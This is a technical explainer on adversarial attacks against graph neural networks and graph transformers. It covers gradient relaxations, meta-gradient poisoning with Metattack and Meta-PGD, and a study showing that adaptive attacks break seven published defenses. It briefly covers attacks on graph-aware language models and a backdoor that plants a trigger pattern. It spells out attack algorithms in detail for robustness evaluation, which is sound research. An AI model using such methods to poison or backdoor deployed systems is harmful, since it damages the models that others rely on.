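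When an eigenvalue is repeated, a tiny perturbation can change the computed eigenvectors abruptly. For example, any two perpendicular unit vectors are valid eigenvectors of the two-by-two identity matrix, but adding a tiny number to one diagonal entry leaves only the two coordinate axes. If an algorithm had returned vectors pointing in other directions, its output would jump. Foth and colleagues avoid this by choosing the valid eigenvectors of the clean graph that fit the perturbation. They take any valid eigenvectors for the repeated eigenvalue as the columns of $\hat U$, compute the matrix $Q$ of eigenvectors of $\hat U^\top \delta L\, \hat U$, and use $\hat U Q$ instead of $\hat U$.

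They also tested a second method, which moves eigenvalues at least $10^{-4}$ apart without changing the eigenvectors and then differentiates the decomposition normally. It was about as effective. In attacks on SAN with 1% of the links, accuracy on one dataset was 54.4% with this method and 54.0% with the estimates.

### Links and nodes that only partly exist

SAN also calculates attention separately for linked and unlinked pairs, with different learned weights, so a pair switches abruptly from one calculation to the other when the attacker flips its link. Foth and colleagues include every pair in both calculations and weight its contribution:

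$$\tilde\alpha_{ij} = \frac{p_{ij}\, e^{w_{ij}}}{\sum_k p_{ik}\, e^{w_{ik}}}.$$

The calculation for linked pairs uses $p_{ij} = A'_{ij}$, and the one for unlinked pairs uses $p_{ij} = 1 - A'_{ij}$. On a discrete graph, every pair counts fully in one calculation and not at all in the other, as in the original. The same change works for Polynormer, which has no position encodings but limits attention to neighbours in its early layers. In GPS, which combines attention with ordinary message passing, it is enough to multiply each neighbour's message by $A'_{ij}$.

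Some of the attacks add nodes to a graph, which creates another jump. Attention reaches every node, so a new node would have its full influence even if its only link had a weight of 0.01. Foth and colleagues estimate the probability $p_i$ that each node is connected to the graph by starting with $p_i = 1$ everywhere and repeating

$$p_i \leftarrow 1 - \prod_{j \in N(i)} \big(1 - A'_{ij}\, p_j\big)$$

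a few times, where $N(i)$ here leaves out $i$ itself. They then weight the node's attention by $p_i$. A new node with a single link of weight 0.2 to an original node gets a probability of about 0.2.

### How the five models held up

All the experiments were evasion attacks with PR-BCD, which used 125 steps and 20 draws of the final graph. For comparison, a random search tried as many perturbed graphs as the adaptive attack evaluated and kept the worst. Foth and colleagues also transferred attacks from a GCN and between the transformers. They attacked 50 test graphs from each of four datasets:

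| Dataset | Task | Average nodes per graph | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUSTER | assign nodes to six artificial clusters, with one labelled node in each | 117 | 50% |
| Reddit Threads | recognize threads that are discussions | 24 | 80% |
| UPFD politifact | detect fake political news from retweets | 131 | 100% |
| UPFD gossipcop | detect fake celebrity news from retweets | 58 | 100% |

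On the two UPFD datasets, the attacker could attach existing accounts from other retweet trees but could not change the original tree. This is like getting real users to retweet a story, so it is a more realistic attack than adding citations to published papers.

The next table gives accuracy with all relaxations switched on. The budget is 1% of the links for CLUSTER, or about 20 flips, and 10% for the others:

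| Model and dataset | Clean | Random search | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphormer, CLUSTER | 77.9% | 66.5% | 52.6% |
| GRIT, CLUSTER | 79.0% | 69.1% | 44.1% |
| SAN, CLUSTER | 76.1% | 65.7% | 54.0% |
| Graphormer, politifact | 92.0% | 85.0% | 67.0% |
| SAN, politifact | 86.0% | 86.0% | 83.5% |
| Graphormer, gossipcop | 98.0% | 61.5% | 38.0% |
| SAN, gossipcop | 98.0% | 87.5% | 91.5% |

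GRIT's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 34.5% on one UPFD dataset and from 84.0% to 75.0% on the other. The published table lists the larger fall under politifact, but the other models' clean accuracies suggest that its two columns are swapped. In the worst cases, adding 2% more links, or about one new account in an average gossipcop tree, halved a model's accuracy.

A GCN was considerably more robust than some of the transformers on the UPFD datasets. On CLUSTER, by contrast, every transformer stayed more accurate than the message-passing models for budgets up to 5%, though the transformers were also more accurate before the attack. CLUSTER has so few labelled nodes that any model is fragile on it. Most of the adaptive flips involved the labelled nodes, and when Foth and colleagues prohibited those flips, Graphormer's accuracy under attack rose from 52.6% to 60.0%.

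On Reddit Threads, accuracy fell close to zero for most models at the largest budgets. This is weak evidence about robustness, because the nodes have no features and an attacker who may change 80% of the links can build an effectively different thread. But random search never worked well on this dataset, so the relaxations must have provided useful gradients.

Foth and colleagues also used the attacks for adversarial training, which made Graphormer far more robust on both UPFD datasets but helped a GCN much less.

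### Is SAN robust?

SAN lost little accuracy on either UPFD dataset, and Foth and colleagues call it surprisingly robust, but the adaptive attack was probably not close to the worst case. On gossipcop it did no better than random search, and on Reddit Threads it was weaker than an attack transferred from a GCN.

The spectral estimates are a likely cause. When Foth and colleagues switched off the estimates' gradients on politifact and kept the other relaxations, SAN's accuracy under attack fell from 83.5% to 77.5%. The workshop version suggests that the estimates may be inaccurate when the attacker adds nodes. SAN may still be more robust than Graphormer, but these attacks are too weak to show it.

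Spectral components are not robust in general, either. *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (2026) reports that OpenGraph's spectral component collapsed at a fifth of the budget when the attack directly perturbed the model's internal representation. An attack on the edges achieved part of this effect.

More relaxations don't always make a stronger attack. The table shows Graphormer's accuracy on CLUSTER at a budget of 1%, depending on which encodings passed gradients to the search:

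| Gradients from | All flips allowed | No flips at labelled nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees and distances | 52.6% | 60.0% |
| Degrees only | 46.8% | 68.5% |
| Distances only | 50.8% | 60.7% |
| Random search | 66.5% | 70.3% |

The degree relaxation alone gave the strongest attack in the first setting but barely beat random search in the second. On the UPFD datasets, weighting nodes by their probability of being connected was usually enough, and the other relaxations added little. An evaluator should therefore run the attack with each relaxation separately and with all of them together.

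It is worth trying perturbed graphs from attacks on other models before designing a new relaxation. Attacks computed on one transformer usually transferred to another better than attacks computed on a GCN, and the best of them was sometimes the strongest attack overall. Foth and colleagues suggest using these graphs as a unit test for new graph transformers, much like the 2022 suite.

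## Attacking through the training run

The attacks on graph transformers left the trained weights unchanged. In a poisoning attack, the model trains on the perturbed graph, so a flip can also change the weights. An attacker can run an evasion attack on a model trained on the clean graph, then use the perturbed graph as training data. Alternatively, the attacker can differentiate through the whole training run, so that the gradient for each flip includes its effect on the weights.

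Reusing an evasion attack takes much less compute and needs no new code, and Mujkanovic and colleagues found it surprisingly strong for global attacks on the small graphs. But the search doesn't account for how the weights will change in response to a flip. Retraining may undo much of the damage, and a flip that seems harmless under the old weights may lead to much worse weights after retraining.

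### The meta-gradient

Suppose training consists of $T$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$, starting from random weights $\theta_0$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell_{\text{train}}(\theta_t, A').$$

The meta-gradient is the gradient of the attack loss with respect to the graph after these $T$ steps. The graph affects the loss directly, because the model uses it to make predictions, and indirectly, because $\theta_T$ comes from training on it:

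$$\frac{d\,\ell_{\text{attack}}}{dA'} = \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{attack}}}{\partial A'} + \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{attack}}}{\partial \theta_T}\, \frac{d\theta_T}{dA'}.$$

The first term is the gradient that an evasion attack uses. For the second, the attacker differentiates the training step itself:

$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dA'} = (I - \alpha H_t)\, \frac{d\theta_t}{dA'} - \alpha\, \frac{\partial^2 \ell_{\text{train}}}{\partial \theta\, \partial A'}.$$

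$H_t$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights, and both second derivatives are evaluated at $\theta_t$. The recursion starts from zero because the initial weights don't depend on the graph. Each step adds the graph's effect on the current update and carries forward its effect on earlier updates.

The software records the training run and works backwards through it, just as ordinary training works backwards through the layers of a network. This avoids computing $d\theta_T/dA'$ explicitly. The tuned GCN from the 2022 study has about 92,000 weights on Cora ML, and the adjacency matrix has 6.2 million entries, so storing that matrix of derivatives would take about 2.3 TB.

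A model with a single weight shows the difference between the two gradients. Its prediction is $\theta a$, where $a$ is a number that the attacker can change, and the training target is 1. The training loss is $\tfrac12(\theta a - 1)^2$, whose gradient with respect to $\theta$ is $a(\theta a - 1)$. With $\theta_0 = 0$ and a learning rate of 0.5, one training step gives

$$\theta_1 = 0 - 0.5 \cdot (-a) = 0.5a.$$

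At $a = 1$, the trained weight $\theta$ and the prediction are both 0.5. If the attacker holds $\theta$ fixed, the derivative of the prediction with respect to $a$ is 0.5. But a model trained on the changed $a$ predicts $0.5a \cdot a = 0.5a^2$, whose derivative at $a = 1$ is 1.0. An evasion gradient therefore omits half of the effect, the half that comes through the weight.

### Metattack

Metattack treats the graph as a hyperparameter, a setting that stays constant during training. For each flip, it trains a model from scratch, computes the meta-gradient, and makes the most promising change:

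```
Input: model f, adjacency matrix A, features X, labels y,
       budget Δ, training steps T

repeat Δ times:
    set θ to its initial value
    train f on A for T steps, recording every step
    g = gradient of the attack loss with respect to A,
        taken back through all T steps
    flip the pair with the highest g_ij · (1 − 2A_ij)
return A
```

Zügner and Günnemann used a linearized GCN as a stand-in for the victim model. In an adaptive attack, $f$ is the defended model, and "train" means the defense's own training procedure, including its penalties.

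Zügner and Günnemann's attacker didn't know the test labels. One variant of Metattack therefore maximizes the loss on the training nodes, on the assumption that a model with high training error will also generalize badly. Another variant trains a model on the clean graph, predicts the missing labels, and maximizes the loss on those predictions. The table shows the share of nodes that a GCN misclassified after training on a graph with 5% of its edges changed. PolBlogs is a network of 1,222 political blogs in two classes.

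| Attack | Cora ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6% | 28.5% | 6.4% |
| DICE | 18.0% | 28.9% | 11.2% |
| Greedy, weights held fixed in the gradient | 17.2% | 28.3% | 7.8% |
| Metattack, training labels | 22.0% | 30.3% | 16.3% |
| Metattack, predicted labels | 24.5% | 34.6% | 22.5% |

The attack with fixed weights retrained the model before every flip but ignored the indirect term in the gradient. It did worse than DICE, although DICE had access to every label. Reused evasion attacks were surprisingly strong in 2022, but they ran PGD on the actual model, mostly with better losses. The weak result from 2019 may therefore have as much to do with the rest of the search as with the missing term.

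Zügner and Günnemann also measured the effects of the poisoned graph and the poisoned weights separately. They changed 25% of Cora ML's edges with Metattack and trained one set of weights on the clean graph and another on the poisoned one. With the clean weights, accuracy was 85% on the clean graph and 83% on the poisoned graph. With the poisoned weights, accuracy was 52% even on the clean graph. The attack works almost entirely by making training produce bad weights, which explains why Metattack's graphs lower accuracy so little in an evasion test.

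This also helps explain where the attack places its flips. The mixed derivative $\partial^2 \ell_{\text{train}} / \partial\theta\,\partial A'$ is zero for any pair of nodes that has no influence on a training node's prediction. In a two-layer GCN, that includes any pair in which both nodes are more than two links away from every training node. *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (2024) traces the uneven distribution of Metattack's flips to this bias towards the training nodes. Li and colleagues' self-training defense benefits from the same bias. If an attacker unrolled that defense's own training, the inner loss would include its provisionally labelled test nodes, and the meta-gradient would then lead to flips around them.

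### Meta-PGD

Metattack can't take back a flip. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore combined the meta-gradient with PGD's fractional flip weights, and called the result Meta-PGD:

```
Input: defended model f, adjacency matrix A, features X, labels y,
       budget Δ, attack iterations E, training steps T,
       step size η, number of draws K

s = zeros, or the flips found by an attack on another model
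repeat E times:
    set θ to its initial value
    train f on A + C∘s for T steps, recording every step
    g = gradient of the attack loss with respect to s,
        taken back through all T steps
    if the length of g is above 1, rescale it to 1
    s = project(s + η g, Δ)
draw K sets of at most Δ flips, with probabilities s
train f on each of the K graphs
return the graph with the highest attack loss after training
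```

The projection and sampling are the same as in PGD. For the GCN, Mujkanovic and colleagues kept PGD's 200 iterations and 100 draws but reduced the base learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01. They also clipped the gradient, which limits its length but preserves its direction. With a maximum length of 1, a gradient of $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, becomes $(0.6, 0.8)$. Clipping is more important for meta-gradients than for ordinary gradients because a large derivative at one training step can grow over the following steps.

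Metattack needs one training run per flip, so a 15% budget on Cora ML takes 760 runs. Meta-PGD needs 300 runs at any budget, 200 for the search and 100 to compare the draws. But attacking once with Metattack also covers every smaller budget, while Meta-PGD has to be repeated for each. An accuracy curve with five budgets would therefore take about 1,500 training runs with Meta-PGD, twice as many as with Metattack.

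### Shortening the training run

Both attacks have to record the training run. Zügner and Günnemann give the memory requirement as $O(N^2 + T\,|\theta|)$, where $N$ is the number of nodes, $T$ the number of training steps, and $|\theta|$ the number of weights. For the tuned GCN on Cora ML, 100 copies of the weights take only about 37 MB. A defense that computes new edge weights as it trains can need far more, because the software also has to keep the intermediate results. A dense matrix with an entry for every pair of nodes in Cora ML takes 25 MB, so a defense that builds two per training step would need about 5 GB for 100 steps.

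The simplest way to save memory is to unroll fewer training steps. Mujkanovic and colleagues recommended considering this for larger graphs, noting that Metattack had worked with very few steps. Metattack's original results were more mixed. Using 10 training steps instead of 100 strengthened the variant with predicted labels on Cora ML, where a GCN's error rate was 29.7% rather than 24.5%, but weakened it on Citeseer (29.9% rather than 34.6%) and PolBlogs (17.4% rather than 22.5%).

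The next table shows what can go wrong in the one-weight model. It gives the model's derivatives with respect to $a$ at $a = 1$ after different numbers of training steps. It also includes a test example with a constant input of 1, whose prediction is $\theta$. The attacker can change this prediction only through the weight, much as a flip near a training node can affect a distant test node through the trained weights.

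| Training steps | Training example, $\theta$ fixed | Training example, through training | Test example, through training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | $+0.50$ |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 | $+0.25$ |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.31 | $-0.66$ |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.02 | $-0.98$ |

After ten steps, the weight has almost completely adapted to $a$, so changing $a$ barely affects the prediction for the training example. An attacker who held $\theta$ fixed would expect a large effect, but retraining removes it. For the test example, the derivative changes sign, so an attacker who unrolled only two steps would increase $a$ to raise the prediction, but this would lower it in a fully trained model.

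A real network has many weights and doesn't behave this neatly. Still, the evaluator should try at least two values of $T$ and always measure the damage after a full training run.

Zügner and Günnemann also tested an approximation that doesn't store the training run. It adds up the ordinary gradients with respect to the graph at every training step and treats the weights as constants each time:

$$g \approx \sum_{t} \frac{\partial\, \ell(\theta_t, A')}{\partial A'}.$$

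With training labels, the approximation was about as strong as the exact meta-gradient on Cora ML (a 21.8% error rate against 22.0%), slightly stronger on Citeseer (31.9% against 30.3%), and weaker on PolBlogs (11.9% against 16.3%). It also used less memory, which made it possible to attack PubMed. There, a version using predicted labels and 30 training steps raised the GCN's error rate from 13.8% to 16.4%, while DICE raised it to 15.3%.

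### Optimizers and random starts

The attack's strength also depends on the optimizer used inside the search. Most GNNs train with Adam, which adjusts each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that Metattack was nearly always stronger when the search used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). For the GCN, they set the learning rate to 1 and limited training to 100 steps. The tuned GCN normally trains with Adam at a learning rate of 0.01 for up to 3,000 steps, and stops early if it no longer improves.

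Adam's rescaling may be the cause. In the one-weight model, the size of Adam's first step is almost exactly the learning rate, regardless of the size of the gradient, so $\theta_1$ is about 0.5 for any positive $a$ that isn't tiny. The prediction becomes $0.5a$, and the derivative through training is 0.5, the same as with $\theta$ fixed, so the gradient no longer includes the indirect effect, at least for this step.

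Switching to SGD is another relaxation, so, as with a relaxed filter, the evaluator has to train the final victim with the defense's original optimizer and stopping rule.

A new random start can also change which flip looks best. In *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) retrained a model 500 times on the same graph with different initial weights and recorded the gradients of two edges. The gradients averaged about 0.004 and 0.007, and flipping the second edge did more damage. But the two distributions overlapped, so in some runs the first edge had the higher gradient and a greedy attacker would have picked it. They computed these gradients through the trained model, not through the training run, but a meta-gradient also depends on the random start.

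Averaging the gradients from $k$ training runs reduces this noise at $k$ times the cost. Liu and colleagues propose a cheaper method for greedy attacks, which adds a fraction $p$ of the previous iteration's gradient to the new one:

$$g_t = \nabla_{A}\, \ell_{\text{attack}} + p\, g_{t-1}.$$

This works because the graph changes by only one flip between iterations, so the old gradient is still informative. They also correct for the size of a flip. For a short list of promising edges, they compute the gradient at several link weights between 0 and 1 and average the results, without retraining. In the toy graph, a single gradient overestimated the gain from link 1–5 by almost half. An average over enough intermediate link weights would come close to the true gain, but only for fixed model weights.

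### RGCN

RGCN gives each node a mean vector $M$ and a variance vector $V$ instead of a single hidden vector. Both start as the node's features. In each layer, the model transforms both vectors and multiplies every entry of the mean by $e^{-\gamma V}$ before it sums over the neighbours. With $\gamma = 1$, the value in the 2022 study, an entry with a variance of 0 counts in full and an entry with a variance of 2 counts for 14%. This is meant to reduce the influence of attacked nodes, which are expected to have a high variance. A penalty in the training loss keeps the first layer's distributions close to a standard normal distribution.

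At the end, RGCN draws the class scores at random:

$$Z = M + R \circ \sqrt{V + \varepsilon},$$

where $R$ contains random numbers from a standard normal distribution and $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-8}$.

All of this is differentiable, and ordinary gradients were enough for a strong evasion attack. For poisoning, Mujkanovic and colleagues had to raise $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-2}$ during the search. The square root is the problem. ReLU sets many variances to exactly zero inside the network, and near zero the square root is extremely steep:

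| | $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$ | $\varepsilon = 10^{-2}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation at $V = 0$ | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| First derivative at $V = 0$ | 5,000 | 5 |
| Second derivative at $V = 0$ | $-2.5 \times 10^{11}$ | $-250$ |

An evasion attack needs only first derivatives, but the meta-gradient contains second derivatives of the training loss. This is probably why the original $\varepsilon$ caused problems only when the attack differentiated through training. The larger value makes the scores slightly noisier, so the final evaluation must use the original.

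### ProGNN

ProGNN trains a GCN on a learned adjacency matrix $S$, which starts as a copy of the graph it receives. Every second training step, it also updates $S$:

1. Take a gradient step that lowers the training loss together with two penalties. One grows with the squared difference between $S$ and the original graph. The other grows with the weight of links between nodes with different features.
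2. Decompose $S$ and subtract a constant from every singular value, stopping at zero. This lowers the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values, and pushes $S$ towards a low rank.
3. Move every entry of $S$ towards zero by a small constant, which removes very weak links.
4. Clip all entries to between 0 and 1.

With the tuned settings for Cora ML, step 2 subtracts 0.1 from each singular value and step 3 subtracts 0.001 from each entry. The untuned version subtracts only 0.015 and 0.000005.

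The attacker's graph enters this procedure in two places, as the starting value of $S$ and in the penalty that keeps $S$ close to that graph. A meta-gradient has to follow both paths. If the attacker differentiates only the GCN and treats $S$ as fixed, changing the input graph appears to have no effect.

Step 2 has the same unstable gradient as SVD-GCN and runs many times during training. Mujkanovic and colleagues left out the nuclear-norm term when they computed gradients through training. Without that term, the relaxed model learns a graph of higher rank than the real ProGNN does, but the search gets usable gradients. Step 3 can also block gradients, because an absent link that stays at zero passes none back. An attacker can give a link some weight from the beginning by starting from a perturbation computed on a GCN, as Mujkanovic and colleagues did in some of their searches. They also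 used random restarts.

Reusing an evasion attack on ProGNN was difficult for a different reason. The final model depended heavily on the random seed, which determines the initial weights and all other random choices. Mujkanovic and colleagues normally used one seed for the model under attack and another for the victim that trained on the perturbed graph. To measure the effect of the seed, they also tested a victim with the same seed as the attacked model. Sharing the seed made the attack stronger against both the GCN and ProGNN, and the difference was especially large for the tuned ProGNN.

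Flips fitted to one trained copy of ProGNN may fail on a copy trained with a different seed, so an evaluator who tested only the second copy might wrongly conclude that ProGNN resists poisoning. Assuming that the attacker knows the seed would avoid this problem, but it would give the attacker more than knowledge of the defense. Mujkanovic and colleagues instead ran the evasion search on several auxiliary models trained with different seeds, which made up for most of the disadvantage of not knowing the seed.

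### GRAND

GRAND is the only one of the seven defenses that doesn't contain a GCN. During training, it blanks out the features of a random half of the nodes and then spreads the remaining features along the links:

$$\bar X = \frac{1}{K+1} \sum_{k=0}^{K} \hat A^k \hat X,$$

where $\hat X$ contains the features after the random removal and $\hat A$ is the normalized adjacency matrix. With $K = 8$, the setting for Cora ML, a node receives features from up to eight links away. An ordinary two-layer network then classifies each row of $\bar X$.

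On Cora ML, GRAND repeats this four times per training step, blanking out different nodes each time. It averages the four predictions for each node and sharpens the average. For two classes with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the sharpening squares both numbers and rescales them to 0.69 and 0.31. A penalty pulls each of the four predictions towards the sharpened average, so the model learns not to depend on any one neighbour's features.

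Unrolling all four copies takes a lot of memory, so Mujkanovic and colleagues used one copy per training step during the search. The penalty then compares a prediction only with a sharpened version of itself, so it no longer enforces agreement between copies. They also wrote their own gradient calculation for the spreading step to save more memory.

The random removal makes the meta-gradient noisy. In any training step, a candidate neighbour has a 50% chance of losing its features, and a link to it looks much less useful when it does. If the random choices change between attack iterations, the search may raise a flip's weight in one iteration and lower it in the next. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore fixed the random seed for all iterations of Metattack and Meta-PGD. This makes the loss comparable across iterations, but it can also overfit the flips to one sequence of removals, so the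 final victim should use new seeds.

Even with these changes, Meta-PGD needed the ProGNN starting point to avoid getting stuck at a low loss. Mujkanovic and colleagues also improved the attack on GRAND by removing the limit on unrolled training steps, which is further evidence that a short training run is not always enough.

### Which poisoning attacks were strongest

Meta-PGD and Metattack with SGD produced most of the strongest global poisoning attacks in the 2022 study. Meta-PGD was slightly more successful overall, but not against every defense, so being able to revise flips seems to help less than one might expect. Meta-PGD may lose part of its advantage because it has to turn fractional weights into complete flips at the end, while Metattack works with a legal graph throughout.

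Metattack with Adam, the defense's normal optimizer, was weaker than even the reused evasion attacks, although it differentiates through training and takes more compute. An evaluator who used it as the standard poisoning test would have done better to reuse the evasion graphs. It makes sense to reuse those graphs first, then run Metattack with SGD, and then start Meta-PGD from the best graph so far.

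The 2022 study includes no such comparison for local attacks, because it only reused evasion attacks for local poisoning. Its local poisoning results therefore leave more room for a stronger attack.

### Adversarially trained models

Adversarial training makes the meta-gradient take far more computation and memory. At every training step, the defender searches for a damaging graph and then adjusts the weights to classify it correctly. The attacker has to differentiate through these searches too. If training takes 100 steps and the defender runs 20 PGD steps before each, one meta-gradient passes through 2,000 PGD steps. Storing one dense table per PGD step would take about 50 GB on Cora ML, and Meta-PGD needs 200 meta-gradients.

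Mujkanovic and colleagues left adversarial training out of their study partly because of the computation required and partly because the method doesn't fit the poisoning setting well. Adversarial training is meant to make a model robust to changes to the clean graph, but a defender whose data has been poisoned has only the perturbed graph. Training the model to make the same predictions for all graphs near the perturbed one could even reinforce the attack.

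An attacker can still reuse an evasion attack, which is no harder to run against an adversarially trained model than against any other because the weights are fixed. But a low success rate would be weak evidence of robustness, since the search would ignore the training procedure, which is the most unusual part of the defense.

### Recent work on meta-gradients

*A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) still describes attacks like Metattack as powerful but computationally intensive. Some recent studies apply the method to new tasks. For example, *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) uses meta-gradients to poison a model that predicts missing links.

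Others avoid the full calculation. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) tests LLaGA and GraphPrompter, two language models that take graphs as input. It computes the perturbed graphs with Nettack or Metattack on a linearized GCN, then retrains the part of each system that passes the graph to the language model. Neither search includes this retraining, so these are transfer attacks, and a model that withstands them may still be fragile.

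*Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes a backdoor attack, which teaches a model to give a chosen answer whenever a node carries a planted pattern. The attack trains the inner model for a limited number of steps, then treats the weights as constants in the gradient. This shortcut worked badly for the greedy attack in the 2019 comparison. It is easier to justify for a backdoor because the planted pattern is also present at test time, so the direct term in the meta-gradient should account for more of the effect.

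Work outside graph learning may offer a better way to save memory. If training runs until its gradient is zero, the final weights satisfy

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{dA'} = -H^{-1}\, \frac{\partial^2 \ell_{\text{train}}}{\partial\theta\, \partial A'},$$

and the attacker doesn't have to record the training run. In the one-weight model at $a = 1$, the trained weight is 1 and both second derivatives are 1, so the formula gives $-1$. The unrolled derivative for the test example had reached $-0.98$ after ten steps.

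For a GCN with 92,000 weights, however, $H$ has about 8.5 billion entries. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) uses the KFAC approximation, which replaces $H$ with products of much smaller matrices. Its experiments include data poisoning on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but that task is very different from attacking a graph defense. The formula also assumes that training has converged, and many GNNs are trained with early stopping to avoid overfitting. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) avoids the need for convergence by unrolling a shortened training run, as Metattack does.

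## Seven defenses attacked in 2022: design and results

Mujkanovic and colleagues used these masks, relaxations and meta-gradients in a single experiment. They attacked all seven defenses and a plain GCN on the same two graphs, and compared the damage with that caused by transfer attacks on the same models.

### Choosing the defenses

A study of seven defenses proves little if its authors pick the seven after seeing which ones break. Mujkanovic and colleagues chose theirs beforehand and reported the results for every defense they assessed. From each category of the 49 published defenses, they usually took the most highly cited one, with a preference for defenses with public code:

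| Strategy | Published defenses | Selected |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the graph before training | 7 | Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN |
| Learn a cleaner graph during training | 4 | ProGNN |
| Adversarial training and related methods | 10 | none |
| Other changes to training | 10 | GRAND |
| Reweight edges by a rule | 5 | GNNGuard |
| Reweight edges with a probabilistic model | 6 | RGCN |
| Use a more robust average | 4 | Soft-Median-GDC |
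| Miscellaneous | 3 | none |

They took two defenses from the first category because both are very popular and they work on unrelated principles.

In 2022, Mujkanovic and colleagues tested every defense against both global and local attacks, each before training (poisoning) and after training (evasion). As far as they could tell, the original paper on Jaccard-GCN had covered only evasion, and the original papers on SVD-GCN, GRAND and GNNGuard had covered only poisoning.

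### Data and comparison attacks

The two graphs were Cora ML, with 2,485 papers, and Citeseer, with 2,110. Each of the five random splits used 10% of the papers for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing.

The 120 local targets in each split were six groups of twenty papers, with 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 to 10, and 15 to 25 neighbours respectively. This deliberately varied sample has a far larger share of well-connected papers than the graphs do, so the local scores don't represent the typical paper.

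For comparison, Mujkanovic and colleagues computed transfer attacks on a GCN with its usual settings and then tested each defense on the perturbed graphs. The local attack was always Nettack. For the global attack, they ran their whole collection of attacks on the GCN and transferred whichever did the most damage at each budget. Most defense papers transfer only one or two attacks, so this baseline was probably a little harder on the defenses than their original tests. That makes the gap between transfer and adaptive attacks more convincing, because it isn't the result of a weak baseline.

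### Retuning the models

The first adaptive attacks used the defenses' published settings, and many of the defenses did badly. Their developers had mostly tuned them against transfer attacks, so a defense might have failed only because of a poor setting, such as a dropout rate that was too low, rather than a flaw in the idea behind it. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore searched for settings that made each defense more robust to adaptive attacks without lowering its clean accuracy.

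They tuned the GCN too, so that better settings alone wouldn't give a defense an advantage. After tuning, the GCN, Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN all had the same layer width, dropout rate, learning rate, weight penalty and stopping rule. Any difference in robustness between these three models therefore comes from Jaccard-GCN's filter or SVD-GCN's low-rank step.

The search found nothing substantially better than the published settings for GNNGuard, or for Soft-Median-GDC on Cora ML, so the study used those settings. GRAND's published settings gave unsatisfactory clean accuracy, so the study includes only a tuned version. For the other defenses, Mujkanovic and colleagues also attacked the original versions to confirm that tuning had helped.

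### How far the scores fell

Adaptive attacks lowered the robustness scores by 40% on average compared with transfer attacks. This is a relative drop in the area under the accuracy curve, for example from 20% to 12%. The drop was statistically significant at the 5% level in 85% of cases. If adaptive attacks were no stronger than transfer attacks, only about 5% of cases should be significant by chance.

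The next table shows what blocked the attack on each defense, how Mujkanovic and colleagues adapted the attack, and the resulting RAUC on Cora ML. The first score in each pair comes from perturbed graphs optimized against the tuned GCN, and the second comes from graphs optimized against the defense itself.

| Model | What blocked the attack | Adaptation during the search | Poisoning | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
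| GCN | nothing | none | 12% | 21% |
| Jaccard-GCN | deleted edges | search only pairs that pass the filter | 20% → 10% | 31% → 18% |
| SVD-GCN | unstable gradients of the low-rank step | weight flips by how much of them survives | 15% → 2% | 28% → 2% |
| RGCN | a steep square root, in poisoning only | raise a small constant | 15% → 11% | 28% → 22% |
| ProGNN | low-rank penalty, sensitivity to the seed | drop the penalty, use several models and restarts | 14% → 10% | 27% → 21% |
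| GNNGuard | similarity cut-off, division by tiny numbers | move the cut-off, raise a small constant | 26% → 10% | 39% → 15% |
| GRAND | noisy and memory-hungry training | fix the seed, use one copy, start from ProGNN's flips | 16% → 13% | 36% → 23% |
| Soft-Median-GDC | no gradient for absent neighbours, top-64 filter | include all distances, drop the filter, start from another model's flips | 18% → 12% | 40% → 29% |

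All seven defenses beat the GCN in both settings on the graphs optimized against the GCN, so a paper on any one of them could have reported an improvement. On the graphs optimized against each defense, however, three score below the GCN under evasion, ProGNN ties with it, and RGCN and GRAND are only one or two points ahead.

The transfer attack also produces the wrong ranking. It makes GNNGuard look like the best defense against poisoning and the second best against evasion, but under GNNGuard's own adaptive evasion attack, only SVD-GCN does worse. An engineer who chose a defense against evasion from the transfer results might have picked a model less robust than the GCN.

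The relative drops in the table average 44% for poisoning and 43% for evasion. Without SVD-GCN, which has the largest drop, they still average 36% and 35%.

The adaptive poisoning attack reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to 24% with a budget of 2.5% of Cora ML's edges, or 126 flips. With a 5% budget, the evasion attack reduced it to 9%, below the roughly 14% expected from guessing uniformly among the seven topics. Every other model, including the undefended GCN, stayed above 70% under the same budgets, so the low-rank step made the GCN far more fragile than it was without a defense.

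### Where some robustness remained

Soft-Median-GDC kept the clearest advantage over the GCN, although its lead under evasion on Cora ML shrank from 19 points of RAUC to eight. GRAND's lead fell from 15 points to two. Under poisoning, neither defense scored more than one point above the GCN in the table.

GRAND did better on Citeseer, where Mujkanovic and colleagues considered it a good choice, but the strongest global attacks reduced every model's RAUC on that graph to well below 10%. Against local attacks, Cora ML was harder to defend than Citeseer, and most defenses did little or no better than the GCN on either graph.

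These two citation graphs are very similar. If how much a defense helps changes between them, its score on either graph is a poor guide to how it would do on a different kind of graph, such as a network of bank transfers. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that researchers developed most defenses on just these two graphs, and they wonder whether robustness might be even worse on others.

They also found that models with higher clean accuracy tended to have a higher RAUC, and concluded that accuracy and robustness do not trade off as they do in image classifiers. Part of this pattern follows from how the score is defined. A model that starts two points higher and loses accuracy at the same rate has a larger area above the MLP's line, although flips harm it just as much. The result does show that none of these defenses had to give up accuracy for robustness, but the study leaves open whether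 better defenses would.
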